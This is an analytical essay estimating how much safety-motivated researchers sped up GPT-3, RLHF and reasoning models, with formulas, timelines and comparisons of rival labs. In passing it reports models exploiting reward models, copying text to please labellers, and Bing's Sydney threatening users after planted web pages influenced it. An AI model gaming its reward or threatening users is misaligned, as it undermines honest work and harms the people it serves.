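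The interval is much too narrow. It excludes two of the three estimates, including the one Cottier weights most heavily. Averaging narrows the range because errors in the three figures are treated as independent, so they tend to cancel. Cottier acknowledges that the errors are correlated and that the interval should probably be wider. The larger problem is that the three estimates differ by almost two years, so they can't all be roughly right. Treating them as rival answers, with his weights as the chance that each is correct, gives a 90% interval from about six months before GPT-3's actual date to about two and a half years after it. The central estimate is still 11 months, but the data hardly constrain it.

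An expected date also differs from lead time. Experts might have expected a model like GPT-3 in April 2021 and been wrong, because nobody was planning one or because a company was building one in secret.

Cottier also estimates lead time more directly. He thinks that if OpenAI had not published the papers, it would have taken six months, with a 90% interval of 1 to 18 months, for another organisation to discover either a model with GPT-3's capabilities or the scaling laws behind it. He gives the same figures for how much knowledge of GPT-3 sped up the scaling work at DeepMind and Google. He inferred these figures, without a calculation, from how surprising GPT-3 was, Irving's remark, and the fact that both companies already had everything else they needed.

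The six-month estimate is probably too short for the question here, for two reasons. It is the time until someone rediscovered either the model or the scaling laws, whichever came first, and Rosenfeld's group already had much of the formula. It also assumes that OpenAI did the work but kept quiet about it, so staff who changed jobs, as Irving did, could still have taken the results to a rival.

Cottier spent about 500 hours on the project and consulted around 30 experts, about 17 of whom had worked on large language models. He says many of his main conclusions rest on argument and intuition, with little hard evidence. His estimates are still useful because he asked people at the companies while their memories were fresh, and because he explains how he reached the 11-month figure in enough detail for others to dispute it.

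### The lead time of GPT-3

The growth in model size before GPT-3 suggests a lead of about eight months, and Cottier estimates six and eleven months. These estimates share some of their evidence, so their agreement is weaker support than it would be if they were independent. If OpenAI alone had lacked safety-motivated researchers, a model as capable as GPT-3 would probably have appeared about ten months later, with an 80% range of three months to two years.

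The lower end is plausible because Sutskever and Radford would still have been at OpenAI with Microsoft's supercomputer, and because Google had already spent comparable amounts on Meena. The delay would have reached two years only if companies had kept growing their models cautiously, as some of Amodei's colleagues preferred. A much longer delay is unlikely because the experiment kept getting cheaper. By May 2022 Meta could train OPT-175B, its copy of GPT-3, for about $1.7 million, a seventh of the original cost. Part of that saving came from methods and software that others had published since GPT-3, but much of it came from newer chips, which could be up to six times as efficient.

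If the whole field, including DeepMind, had lacked safety-motivated researchers, the central estimate of the delay would rise to about fifteen months, with a range of six months to three years. Google or Microsoft would have had to risk building such a model for ordinary commercial reasons, and neither had done so by May 2020.

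## Preference learning: who else was training models on human judgements?

GPT-3 could write essays, poems and simple programs, but it often didn't do what people asked. OpenAI corrected much of this with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Critics often cite RLHF when they accuse safety researchers of speeding up AI, and the accusation has some merit, since OpenAI's version came mostly from people worried about advanced AI. But other researchers had been training machines on human judgements since at least 2008, and a group in Germany published a very similar method for text in the same month as OpenAI.

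### How RLHF works

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues used RLHF to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT. They hired about 40 contractors and collected prompts, mostly ones that OpenAI's customers had typed into earlier models.

The process began with ordinary supervised training. Contractors wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts, and GPT-3 learned to imitate those answers. The resulting model usually answered in roughly the right form. For another set of about 33,000 prompts, contractors ranked four to nine model-written answers per prompt. Ranking is a quick way to collect comparisons, because ordering nine answers gives 36 pairs.

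The reward model learns from these pairs. OpenAI's had 6 billion parameters and gave each answer to a prompt a single score, *r*. The chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B is then 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)), the formula given earlier. Statisticians call this the Bradley-Terry model, after a 1952 paper.

Training adjusts the reward model to reduce −ln(P), where P is the probability the model gave to the choice a person made. Suppose A scores 2 and B scores 1, which gives A a 73% chance of being chosen. If the contractor chose A, the loss is 0.31. If the contractor chose B, the loss is 1.31, and training pushes the scores closer together or reverses them. Even a perfect reward model would often mispredict individual choices, since the contractors agreed with each other only about 73% of the time.

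In the last stage, the language model answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and PPO makes the high-scoring ones slightly more likely. Nobody has to read these answers, so this stage can use far more of them than people could judge. But the reward model is reliable only for text similar to what it learned from. If the language model changes too much, it can end up producing strange text that scores well and that nobody likes. OpenAI therefore subtracted a penalty for drifting away from the supervised model:

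reward = r − β × ln(p_new / p_old)

Here p_new is the probability that the model being trained assigns to the answer, p_old is the probability that the supervised model assigns to it, and β sets the strength of the penalty. If β is 0.1 and the answer has become 20 times as likely, the penalty is 0.1 × ln 20, or about 0.3 points.

Contractors preferred InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time. They even preferred answers from a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to answers from the full 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. The reinforcement learning took only 1.6% as much compute as pretraining GPT-3. *InstructGPT, and the arrival of RLHF*, a short note from soon afterwards, pointed out that these results should interest even people who cared only about capabilities.

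### From backflips to InstructGPT

Before 2017, most machine learning researchers Christiano talked to thought training AI on human evaluations was impractical because the evaluations cost too much. The alignment schemes he cared most about all depended on such training, so when he joined OpenAI full-time that year, he set out to show it could work. He considered simulating the human feedback, but his manager, Dario Amodei, persuaded him that feedback from real people would be more convincing.

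In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed people pairs of one- to two-second video clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game and asked which was better. On eight robotics tasks, 700 comparisons were enough to train programs that nearly matched those that could see the true score. On Atari games, with 5,500 comparisons, the method did as well as ordinary reinforcement learning on some games but much worse on others, and it never beat the first level of Qbert. It also taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, which have no obvious scoring formula, with 900 comparisons in under an hour.

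The experiment showed that human feedback could be cheap. People gave feedback on less than 1% of what the program did, because the reward model judged the rest. For an Atari game, about five hours of labelling cost $36 at the minimum wage, and the computing cost $25. The experiment also showed that the labelling had to continue during training. When the researchers collected all the comparisons at the start, the program playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points without scoring any, which led to endless rallies.

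Training language models on human judgements took longer. In mid-2017 Alec Radford helped Christiano build an LSTM prototype, but the results weren't good enough to justify a bigger version. Geoffrey Irving then joined OpenAI and in 2018 started a larger team to work on language models. Christiano had hoped to finish a first version in the first half of that year, but it took until September 2019.

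*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon et al., 2019) describes that version, which used a 774-million-parameter GPT-2. The researchers asked people to pick the best of four continuations of a passage, and after 5,000 such choices people preferred the fine-tuned model's text to the original's 86% of the time. Summarising went less well. With 60,000 choices, the model learned mostly to copy whole sentences. The labellers liked its summaries better than human-written ones, but no better than the first three sentences of the article. The researchers suspected that labellers were using copying as a quick sign of accuracy.

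A year later, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) reported much better results with larger models and closer supervision of the labellers. People preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with RLHF to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times as large. Summary length explained about a third of RLHF's advantage in the 6.7-billion-parameter models.

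The papers in this series all mention safety. Stiennon and colleagues, for example, say their methods came partly from "longer-term concerns about the misalignment of AI systems". Judging by what people said at the time, this work was clearly safety-motivated.

### The work outside the safety community

In 2008 Bradley Knox and Peter Stone, at the University of Texas, introduced TAMER, a method in which a person watches a program and signals approval or disapproval. The program learns to predict those signals and chooses the actions it predicts the person will approve of most. TAMER worked on simple tasks such as Tetris.

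In 2011 and 2012, Riad Akrour, Marc Schoenauer and Michèle Sebag, in France, replaced these signals with comparisons between whole attempts at a task. Aaron Wilson and two colleagues in Oregon used comparisons of short clips, though a simulated person made the comparisons. Christiano and colleagues say their algorithm follows the same basic approach as Akrour's, and their way of asking for feedback closely follows Wilson's. They present scale as their main contribution. Akrour's methods relied on hand-designed features and worked on machines with about four moving parts, while Christiano's method worked on robots with dozens and learned Atari games from the screen.

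Others were also trying to train larger networks on human feedback. In September 2017, three months after Christiano's result, Stone and researchers at the US Army Research Laboratory published Deep TAMER, which learned the Atari game Bowling from about 15 minutes of human feedback. They could have read Christiano's paper by then, but they were extending Stone's own method. Someone would therefore probably have trained deep networks on human feedback within a year even without OpenAI.

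Machine translation researchers wanted their systems to learn from users, who can rate a translation much more easily than they can write a better one. From 2016, Julia Kreutzer, Stefan Riezler and others at Heidelberg studied how to train translation systems on such ratings. In May 2018 they trained a reward model on human ratings of only 800 translations and used it for reinforcement learning. This raised the system's score by more than a point on the usual test of overlap with human translations. They had also tried learning from customers' star ratings on eBay, but those ratings proved too unreliable to help. That may be one reason companies were slow to adopt the approach.

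At MIT, Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues worked on chatbots in *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog* (2019). They thought asking people to press a button after each answer wouldn't scale, so they used signs of enjoyment in the conversations, such as cheerful replies and long chats. Their models were recurrent networks, but the researchers trained them with the same kind of drift penalty that OpenAI later used.

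The closest match to OpenAI's work was *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries* (Böhm, Gao and colleagues, 2019), by researchers in Darmstadt and at Bar-Ilan University in Israel. They trained a reward model on existing human ratings of 2,500 news summaries, using BERT to represent the text. Training the model to predict which of two summaries people preferred, using the Bradley-Terry formula, generally worked better than training it to predict the ratings directly.

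Böhm and colleagues then used the reward model to train two summarising programs. One selected sentences from the article, and five people rated its summaries of 30 articles at 2.52 out of 3 on average, compared with 2.27 for the best rival. The other also rephrased the sentences, and its summaries averaged 2.20, up from 1.75 when the same program was trained on the standard automatic score. These tests were small, but the researchers rightly suggested applying the idea to other kinds of text generation, including dialogue.

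### Who borrowed from whom

| Date | Work | Type of judgement | Safety-motivated | Links between the two groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | TAMER | Approval or disapproval | No | – |
| 2011–12 | Akrour, Wilson | Comparisons of behaviour | No | – |
| June 2017 | Christiano and colleagues | Comparisons of clips | Yes | Follows Akrour and Wilson |
| May 2018 | Kreutzer | Ratings of translations | No | Published after Christiano's paper |
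| July 2019 | Jaques and colleagues | Reactions in conversation | No | Cites Christiano's paper |
| September 2019 | Böhm and colleagues | Ratings of summaries | No | Doesn't cite Christiano's paper |
| September 2019 | Ziegler and colleagues | Best of four texts | Yes | Takes drift penalty from Jaques, cites Kreutzer |
| September 2020 | Stiennon and colleagues | Comparisons of summaries | Yes | Follows Böhm as well as Ziegler |
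| 2022 | Ouyang and colleagues | Rankings of answers | Yes | Cites Kreutzer, Jaques and Böhm |

OpenAI's researchers took at least as much from others' work as others took from theirs. They took the basic approach from preference-based reinforcement learning and the drift penalty from Jaques, who had first used it in 2017 to train programs that compose music.

Böhm's result is the best candidate for an independent rediscovery. The Darmstadt group shared no authors with OpenAI, and Ziegler and colleagues call its paper "concurrent work". The paper doesn't cite Christiano's experiments, though the group may still have known about them. It does cite Kreutzer's translation work and the group's own earlier research on learning summaries from preferences, which together contain most of what the group needed.

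The Darmstadt group, though, kept BERT's parameters fixed and used reinforcement learning only to choose which sentences to extract, while OpenAI trained every part of a large language model to write its own text. The remaining work was mostly engineering, which would have been hard for a university group to afford but not for Google or Facebook.

So without OpenAI, the field would still have had the basic recipe for preference learning on text at about the same time. OpenAI was ahead mainly in applying it to very large models, partly because it had learned to manage labellers, which accounted for much of the improvement in its summaries between 2019 and 2020. But the failed prototype of 2017 suggests that OpenAI couldn't benefit much from its early start until its language models improved. If Christiano's robot experiments had come out two years later, InstructGPT might have been delayed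 by only a few months.

### Other ways to make GPT-3 useful

RLHF's lead time also depends on whether something simpler would have done the same job. One candidate was instruction tuning, in which developers rewrite existing language datasets as instructions with answers and train a model on them. Google published one such model, FLAN, in September 2021, and a large open collaboration published another, T0, a month later. Neither needed human judgements of its own answers.

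Ouyang and colleagues tested the idea by training GPT-3 on the FLAN and T0 datasets, using about a million examples from each. Both versions did worse than a GPT-3 trained only to imitate the contractors' answers. The FLAN version won 30% of comparisons against it, the T0 version 27% and InstructGPT 73%. The public datasets were mostly tasks that a computer can easily mark, such as classification and short factual questions. Those tasks made up only about 18% of what OpenAI's customers asked for, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%. This is good evidence against those datasets, but a company could have paid people to write more suitable ones.

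Google's chatbot LaMDA is a more serious rival. It succeeded Meena, whose developers had already asked people whether its answers were sensible and specific. For LaMDA, crowdworkers also rated whether answers were interesting and safe, meaning not offensive or harmful. Google trained the model to predict these ratings. LaMDA then generated several candidate answers, discarded those with low predicted safety, and gave the user the best remaining one. Google's paper came out in January 2022, the same month as InstructGPT, and fear of advanced AI did not motivate the work.

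This method effectively uses a reward model, but no reinforcement learning. Its weakness is that it can only choose from answers the model already produces. If 1% of a model's answers are good, the chance of finding at least one among 16 is 1 − 0.99¹⁶, or 15%. With 64 candidates the chance is 47%, but each question takes four times as much computation. Still, OpenAI's best version of WebGPT also used this kind of selection after supervised training, rather than reinforcement learning.

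A developer can avoid this extra computation at run time by training the model on the winning answers. OpenAI did this with text-davinci-002, released in early 2022. Scale AI's *How Much Better is OpenAI’s Newest GPT-3 Model?* explains that it was trained by supervised learning on answers people had written and model answers people had rated highly. Anyone with LaMDA's ratings could have done the same.

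Direct preference optimisation, which Rafael Rafailov and colleagues at Stanford published in 2023, removes both the separate reward model and the trial and error. It relies on the fact that, with the drift penalty, the best possible model has an exact formula: multiply the old probability of each answer by e^(r/β), then rescale so that the probabilities sum to one. Turning this around gives

r = β × ln(p_new / p_old) + a constant

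The constant is the same for every answer to a given prompt, so it cancels when the Bradley-Terry formula compares two of them. The developer can therefore put the language model's own probabilities into that formula and train directly on people's choices. *InstructionCP* (2024) lists two further variants, one of which needs only a label for whether each answer is desirable.

Direct Preference Optimization shows that reinforcement learning wasn't essential, but it is weak evidence about what would have happened without RLHF. Rafailov and colleagues derived the method from RLHF's objective, after ChatGPT had made the problem famous.

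### Would supervised training have been enough?

In early 2023 Christiano argued that RLHF had mattered little commercially, because training models to imitate good answers worked nearly as well. He thought ChatGPT would have had a very similar effect if OpenAI had instead trained it on examples of good conversations. In his view, it succeeded because it was a conversational assistant that anyone could easily use, when few people realised how good language models had become.

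Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, disagreed. He saw RLHF as the only substantial difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and he estimated ChatGPT's effect on AI investment at around $10 billion. He argued that good training conversations would have been much harder to produce and would have given OpenAI less control over details such as whether the chatbot said anything controversial. He said earlier chatbots had failed largely for that reason. Christiano replied that the main problem with earlier chatbots was that their underlying models were much weaker, and that OpenAI had improved its models considerably between GPT-3 and ChatGPT.

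Christiano's main evidence was that text-davinci-003 was only modestly better than its predecessor, text-davinci-002, in direct comparisons he had seen. Scale AI reports that OpenAI released text-davinci-003 on 28 November 2022, two days before ChatGPT, and trained it with PPO against a reward model.

Outside researchers didn't find the difference obvious either. In November 2022 a widely read essay blamed RLHF for the older model's tendency to give nearly the same answer every time. OpenAI then disclosed that this model hadn't been trained with RLHF.

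This comparison has two problems. The older model is an imperfect example of a world without RLHF because it learned from answers that people had rated. Some of those answers may even have come from models with RLHF, since OpenAI described its method as distilling the best completions from all its models. This makes supervised training look better than it would have been on its own. OpenAI also said that engines with the same training method might have used different data, so the two models may have differed in other ways, which could favour either method.

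InstructGPT offers a better-controlled test because its supervised and RLHF versions both started from the same GPT-3. People preferred the RLHF version to GPT-3 85% of the time and to the supervised version 73% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, those rates correspond to leads of 1.7 and 1.0 points, which suggests that supervised training alone achieved about 40% of the improvement. This estimate is rough because people's choices don't fit the formula exactly. Contractors also put much more work into the RLHF version, and some of that effort could have gone into writing more examples.

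Habryka's best example was "Sydney", the chatbot that Microsoft added to its Bing search engine in February 2023. It produced insults and threats, and told one journalist that it loved him. The writer Gwern Branwen guessed that Microsoft had trained it on transcripts of conversations, without RLHF. If so, Habryka thought, companies needed RLHF, rather than just supervised training, to make a chatbot that could earn money.

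But this was a guess about how Microsoft had trained Sydney. Another commenter thought Microsoft had done the supervised training badly, since Sydney repeated itself in ways that text-davinci-002 and LaMDA did not. Sydney could also search the web, where some users planted pages to influence it. Microsoft kept the product running by limiting each conversation to a few questions. So Sydney shows that a powerful model with poor training can embarrass a company, but not that good supervised training would have failed.

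Still, Sydney points to a weakness in Christiano's evidence. As Branwen noted, scores on ordinary tasks are a poor guide to how a chatbot will behave when thousands of people try to make it misbehave. A company deciding whether to release a chatbot cares a great deal about its worst answers. People can write thousands of good examples without covering most of the ways a model can go wrong, whereas RLHF penalises the model's own mistakes. LaMDA's safety filter also targeted the model's own mistakes, without reinforcement learning.

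Two other cases support Christiano. Character.AI, a startup whose founders had worked on Meena and LaMDA, opened its chatbots to the public in September 2022 and impressed many users. The chatbots appeared to rely on prompts and training on dialogue, though the company could have used RLHF without announcing it. In May 2023, researchers at Meta and several universities published LIMA, a 65-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on 1,000 carefully chosen examples. People judged its answers at least as good as those of text-davinci-003 in 65% of cases. However, LIMA started from a newer pretrained model, and the comparison used only 300 prompts.

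Supervised training with selection by human ratings would probably have been good enough for a popular chatbot, given a strong model and a careful team. Imitation alone is less likely to have been enough, mainly because it leaves in bad answers.

### Had any other company built RLHF?

Habryka also pointed out that by late 2022, two and a half years after GPT-3, no other laboratory focused on capabilities had built its own RLHF system. He left out Anthropic because many of the same people worked there. If RLHF was an obvious next step, it is strange that Google and Meta hadn't taken it.

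Habryka was wrong about DeepMind. In March 2022 it published GopherCite, which answered questions with supporting quotations and learned from human preferences through reinforcement learning. Its chatbot Sparrow followed in September. People chose between Sparrow's answers and tried to make it break rules from a list of 23. DeepMind trained one reward model on the choices and another on the rule violations, then used both for reinforcement learning.

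But Sparrow does little to support Christiano's argument, because Irving was one of its senior researchers and had worked on OpenAI's first language model trained with RLHF. Habryka had asked for examples that didn't come from Christiano's colleagues or people close to them, which rules out both DeepMind and Anthropic.

The large companies outside this circle were using human judgements in other ways. In 2019, Facebook researchers published a chatbot that asked dissatisfied users what it should have written and learned from their replies. The same year, Amazon researchers trained a conversation model on human evaluations, but adapted the method to need only supervised training. BlenderBot 3, which Meta opened to the American public in August 2022, also learned from users' feedback without reinforcement learning. It soon attracted bad publicity for insulting Meta's chief executive. Its underlying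 model was much weaker than ChatGPT's, so the training method may not have been to blame.

These examples suggest that training models on human feedback was an obvious idea, and that using reinforcement learning to do it was less obvious. The safety researchers therefore probably had more effect on how the technique worked than on when it appeared.

Habryka also recalled that before ChatGPT, people working on RLHF had argued that it was valuable partly because nobody else was likely to do it. They can't also defend it by saying that it would have happened anyway. Christiano answered that he had always expected others to get there eventually, but that doing it earlier was still useful because researchers could start on the harder problems sooner. His position is consistent, but it means that a larger benefit from starting early usually comes with a larger speed-up.

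Christiano suggested John Schulman as someone who might have done the work in his place. Schulman specialised in reinforcement learning and moved to language models after GPT-3's success, so it is very plausible that he would have invented a similar method, though it is uncertain whether he counts as safety-motivated.

### The lead time of RLHF

If no safety-motivated researcher had worked on training models from human preferences, but GPT-3 had still appeared on schedule, OpenAI's customers would still have wanted a model that followed instructions. Before InstructGPT, the company was already offering them versions of GPT-3 that had learned to do this only from written examples. The next step would have been to add human ratings, as Google did for LaMDA.

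There is perhaps a 60% chance that this would have worked about as well as RLHF, after an average delay of three months while developers improved it. Otherwise, someone would have had to combine reward models with reinforcement learning at scale. That might have taken 15 months on average, given that Schulman was at OpenAI and there were published recipes from Heidelberg and Darmstadt. The average delay across both cases is 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 15, or about eight months, with an 80% range of one to twenty months.

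If Schulman also counts as safety-motivated, the longer wait might average two years, because Google or Meta would have had to change its approach, and the shorter one might average four months. That would raise the estimated lead time to about a year, with an 80% range of one month to two and a half years.

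## Reasoning models: a recent test of how fast others follow

OpenAI previewed its reasoning model o1 on 12 September 2024, and DeepSeek released R1, which was about as good at mathematics, on 20 January 2025. This gap of just over four months is unusually well documented, so it is a useful check on the lead times estimated for older advances.

The advance was also large. The best score on Epoch AI's capability index, which combines many benchmarks, has risen by 14 points a year since o1, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning training. Part of that difference is presumably because companies now put more effort into reasoning models.

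### Rewarding answers that a computer can check

A chain of thought is the text a model writes while working toward its answer. A transformer does a fixed amount of calculation for each token, so on a long problem it needs to write down intermediate results and read them back. *NN Inner Monologue*, a web page on the technique, illustrates why small improvements in accuracy per step matter. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time solves 59% of five-step problems (0.9⁵), while one that gets each step right 99% of the time solves 95%.

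Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, describe how DeepSeek trained a model to do this well. They started with a pretrained model and gave it no worked examples. For each problem, the model wrote 16 attempts. A program then checked each final answer against the correct one, or ran the model's code on test cases, and gave a reward for a correct result. There was also a small formatting requirement. The training then compared each attempt with the other 15:

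advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

Suppose that 4 of the 16 attempts are correct and each earns one point. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so a correct attempt has an advantage of +1.73 and a wrong one −0.58. Training then makes the correct attempts more likely and the wrong ones less likely, without anyone judging the steps. Over 10,400 rounds, accuracy on a hard American school mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The chains of thought grew much longer, and the model began to write "wait" partway through and correct its mistakes.

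The output of this first version, R1-Zero, mixed Chinese and English and was hard to read. For R1, DeepSeek added some readable examples and a later training stage that used reward models like those in RLHF.

The method works only if the model already succeeds occasionally. When all 16 attempts at a problem fail, they get the same reward and the model learns nothing from them. R1-Zero initially succeeded in 15.6% of attempts on average. On a problem with that success rate, all 16 attempts fail only 7% of the time, but on a problem far beyond the model's ability, they almost always do. DeepSeek's early trials on models with 7 and 16 billion parameters failed, while later ones on much larger models worked. Better pretrained models therefore probably made the method workable for many groups at about the same time.

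### From a text adventure to o1

| Date | Work | Safety-motivated |
|---|---|---|
| July 2020 | Hobbyists get GPT-3 to work in steps | No |
| October 2021 | Cobbe and colleagues (OpenAI) train answer verifiers | Not explicitly |
| November 2021 | Nye and colleagues (Google) train models to use scratchpads | No |
| January 2022 | Wei and colleagues (Google) publish chain-of-thought prompting | No |
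| March 2022 | Zelikman and colleagues (Stanford and Google) train a model on its own successful chains | No |
| May 2022 | Kojima and colleagues (Tokyo and Google) use "Let's think step by step" | No |
| November 2022 | Uesato and colleagues (DeepMind) compare grading steps with grading answers | Partly |
| May 2023 | Lightman and colleagues (OpenAI) grade individual steps at scale | Partly |
| February 2024 | DeepSeek publishes the training algorithm it later used for R1 | No |
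| September 2024 | OpenAI previews o1 | Mostly not |
| November 2024 | DeepSeek and Alibaba preview reasoning models; the Allen Institute for AI releases Tülu 3 | No |
| January 2025 | DeepSeek releases R1; Moonshot, another Chinese company, releases Kimi k1.5 | No |

The idea of having a model work in steps depended very little on who found it first. According to *NN Inner Monologue*, players of AI Dungeon, a text adventure game that ran on GPT-3, and other early users discovered it in July 2020. GPT-3 usually failed at multiplication, but it could often succeed if a character in a story talked through the calculation. Several groups later rediscovered the trick. An early forum post, *You can probably amplify GPT3 directly*, connected it to amplification, Christiano's scheme for answering hard questions by splitting them into easier ones, but the players didn't need alignment theory to find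 it. When Jan Kulveit's group decided in early 2023 not to publish its thoughts on scratchpads, the basic idea had been public for two and a half years.

Academic papers made the idea respectable and measured its effect. MIT CSAIL's *Notes on Teaching GPT-3 Adding Numbers* traces the work on written explanations back to 2017. Wei and colleagues showed a large Google model a few worked examples before each question, which raised its score on school word problems from 18% to 57%. Kojima and colleagues got much of the benefit by adding a single sentence to the prompt.

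Cobbe and colleagues took a different approach to the same word problems. They trained a second model, a verifier, to estimate whether an answer was correct. They then had GPT-3 write many answers and kept the one the verifier rated most likely to be correct, which raised the score from 33% to 55%. John Schulman was a coauthor, but the paper presented verifiers as a way to improve models' performance at mathematics.

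R1's closest ancestor is STaR, a method from Zelikman and colleagues in which a model repeatedly writes chains of thought and trains on those that reach the correct answer. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) lists several later methods that also used the final answer as the reward. Training on checkable answers was therefore a known idea two and a half years before o1, though nobody had shown that it could produce gains as large as o1's.

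### What became of step-by-step grading

Grading individual reasoning steps, also called process supervision, has the clearest link to safety in this history. If developers reward only results, a system may learn to get them in ways that people wouldn't approve of. Rewarding each sound step should teach it to reason in ways that people can follow and endorse. Uesato and colleagues, who included Geoffrey Irving, found that both kinds of feedback led to similar accuracy on final answers, but that feedback on steps did more to make the reasoning sound. Lightman and colleagues collected about 800,000 human judgements of steps and trained a verifier on them. Using it to choose among many attempts gave correct solutions to 78% of a set of competition problems, compared with 72% for a verifier trained only on final answers. They argued that the method improved both safety and capability.

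DeepSeek tried grading individual reasoning steps and abandoned it. Guo and colleagues report that it was hard to define a step in general reasoning or tell whether one was right, since models judged steps poorly and human labelling was too slow. The model also learned to exploit the reward model, and retraining the reward model took extra computation. They found step grading useful for choosing among finished answers, and warn that their failure doesn't prove it can't work. The Kimi Team (2025), in *Kimi k1.5*, also rewarded only the final answer. The safety-motivated work was therefore unnecessary for either model, and DeepSeek may even have lost some time trying it.

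OpenAI's own use of step grading is less clear, because *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports o1's results without detailing how OpenAI trained it. With one attempt per problem, OpenAI's earlier model GPT-4o solved 9% of the competition problems and o1 solved 74%. o1 reached 93% when a learned scoring function ranked 1,000 attempts per problem. That function sounds like a verifier, but most of the improvement over GPT-4o came without it.

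Hunter Lightman went on to work on o1. In Sequoia Capital's *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team*, he recalled that the new method beat all of OpenAI's earlier specialised mathematics systems, probably including the step-graded ones. OpenAI pointed out that a readable chain of thought could help people monitor a model, but the researchers talked mainly about mathematics, games and general intelligence. Safety motives seem to have contributed to o1 but not to have been the main reason for it.

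### Did the followers need o1?

R1 and Kimi k1.5 came out within days of each other, too close together for either team to have copied the other's paper. But both teams had seen o1, and the Kimi Team cites OpenAI when proposing to train chains of thought by reinforcement learning. They may have finished at the same time because both were following o1, rather than because they made the same discovery independently.

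DeepSeek, however, had started this work before September 2024. Its algorithm paper from that February was already about reinforcement learning for mathematics. For Tülu 3, the Allen Institute started from the RLHF procedure and, for problems with checkable answers, replaced the reward model with a program that checked the answers. The gains were much smaller than o1's. Google was also close to part of the idea. In August 2024, researchers at Google DeepMind and Berkeley found that extra computation while answering could let a small model beat one 14 times larger, according to *o1* (2024), a web page about the model.

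Little evidence suggests that R1 depended on copying o1's reasoning. OpenAI hid the raw chains of thought, partly for competitive advantage. DeepSeek's pretraining data did contain many answers from OpenAI's models, which DeepSeek says it collected unintentionally from the web. In Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, DeepSeek's researchers denied that R1's success depended on rivals' output. Their best evidence is an experiment on a small mathematics model that Alibaba had released in August 2024, before anyone outside OpenAI could have collected o1's answers. Reinforcement learning raised the model's score on the competition problems to 22%, while Alibaba's own tuned version scored 8%. The experiment shows that the recipe works without o1's outputs, but not that DeepSeek would have invested as much in it without knowing that OpenAI had succeeded.

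### Why four months is too short

The time a rival takes to match an advance after seeing it is a follower's delay, whereas lead time assumes that the rival never saw it. The two differ mainly in how much searching the rival has to do:

follower's delay = search after the news + time to build

lead time = search without the news + time to build

Suppose building a reasoning model takes three months, and finding the method takes one month with the news and nine months without it. The follower's delay is then four months, and the lead time is a year.

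In this case, the news that the method worked was valuable to rivals. Noam Brown told Sequoia Capital that OpenAI had spent years on the research, that much of it hadn't worked, and that the path "was never clear". The announcement of o1 showed every rival that reinforcement learning on chains of thought worked, and that scores kept rising with more training and more thinking time. A research manager who had been splitting people among several ideas could now put them all on this one.

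The lead time is therefore usually at least as long as the follower's delay. It could be shorter if the news slowed rivals down, as it did for some protein researchers who changed course after losing a race. An AI company has less reason to change course, because customers will still buy the second reasoning model.

The four-month gap depends on which releases one compares. DeepSeek put a preview of its reasoning model online on 20 November 2024, ten weeks after o1's preview, and Alibaba followed eight days later. But R1 solved 80% of the competition problems, compared with 45% for o1-preview, the version the public could use in September, and 74% for the full version of o1, which was then unreleased. On graduate-level science questions, R1 was slightly behind both.

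OpenAI's private lead was longer. In November 2023 the press reported that an internal project called Q* could solve school-level mathematics problems, and later reports identified it as the forerunner of o1. If Q* was an early form of the same method, OpenAI had the method for ten months without a rival releasing anything comparable. If the average wait for a rediscovery was four months, the chance of a gap that long was e^(−10/4), or 8%. If the average was eight months, the chance was 29%. This is weak evidence that the average wait was longer than four months, because Q* may have been far from a finished model and rivals may also have had unreleased work.

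### How far rivals trail the leader

Judging by later models, R1 seems to have followed only slightly faster than usual. Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by 4 to 14 months since 2023, with an average of seven. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) cites a 2024 Epoch estimate that open-weight models, which anyone can download, lagged by 5 to 22 months, depending on the task. Edwards and Emberson (2026) report in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* that the lag has averaged four months since January 2026, slightly up from three in their group's October 2025 estimate.

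These averages depend heavily on the method. scaling01 points out in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that scores jump with each release, so a follower rarely has exactly the same score as an earlier leader. For example, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 on Epoch AI's index in April 2026. GPT-5 had scored 150.0 eight months earlier, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro 153.5 five months earlier, so the lag was somewhere between five and eight months.

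The choice of tests can matter even more. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier, while DeepSeek's own results implied about two. CAISI's figure is more convincing because the center chose its tests in advance and some were not public. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) gives the gap between the best American and Chinese models as 2.7%, but that figure is hard to convert into months without knowing how fast scores are rising.

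American rivals have sometimes caught up faster. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro passed o1 on Epoch's index in March 2025, three and a half months after the full version of o1 came out. All these lags are follower's delays, since every company can study its rivals' products and hire their staff. They also include time lost to chip shortages, which would delay even a follower that knew exactly what to do.

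### The lead time of reasoning models

Without OpenAI, at least five groups could plausibly have found the method: DeepSeek, Google DeepMind, Alibaba, Moonshot and the Allen Institute. If each had a 30 to 50% chance per year, the first would have found it in three and a half to seven months on average. Building a first version would have taken about two and a half months more, judging by DeepSeek's preview, for a total of six to nine months. A reasonable estimate of the lead time is eight months, with an 80% range of four to eighteen.

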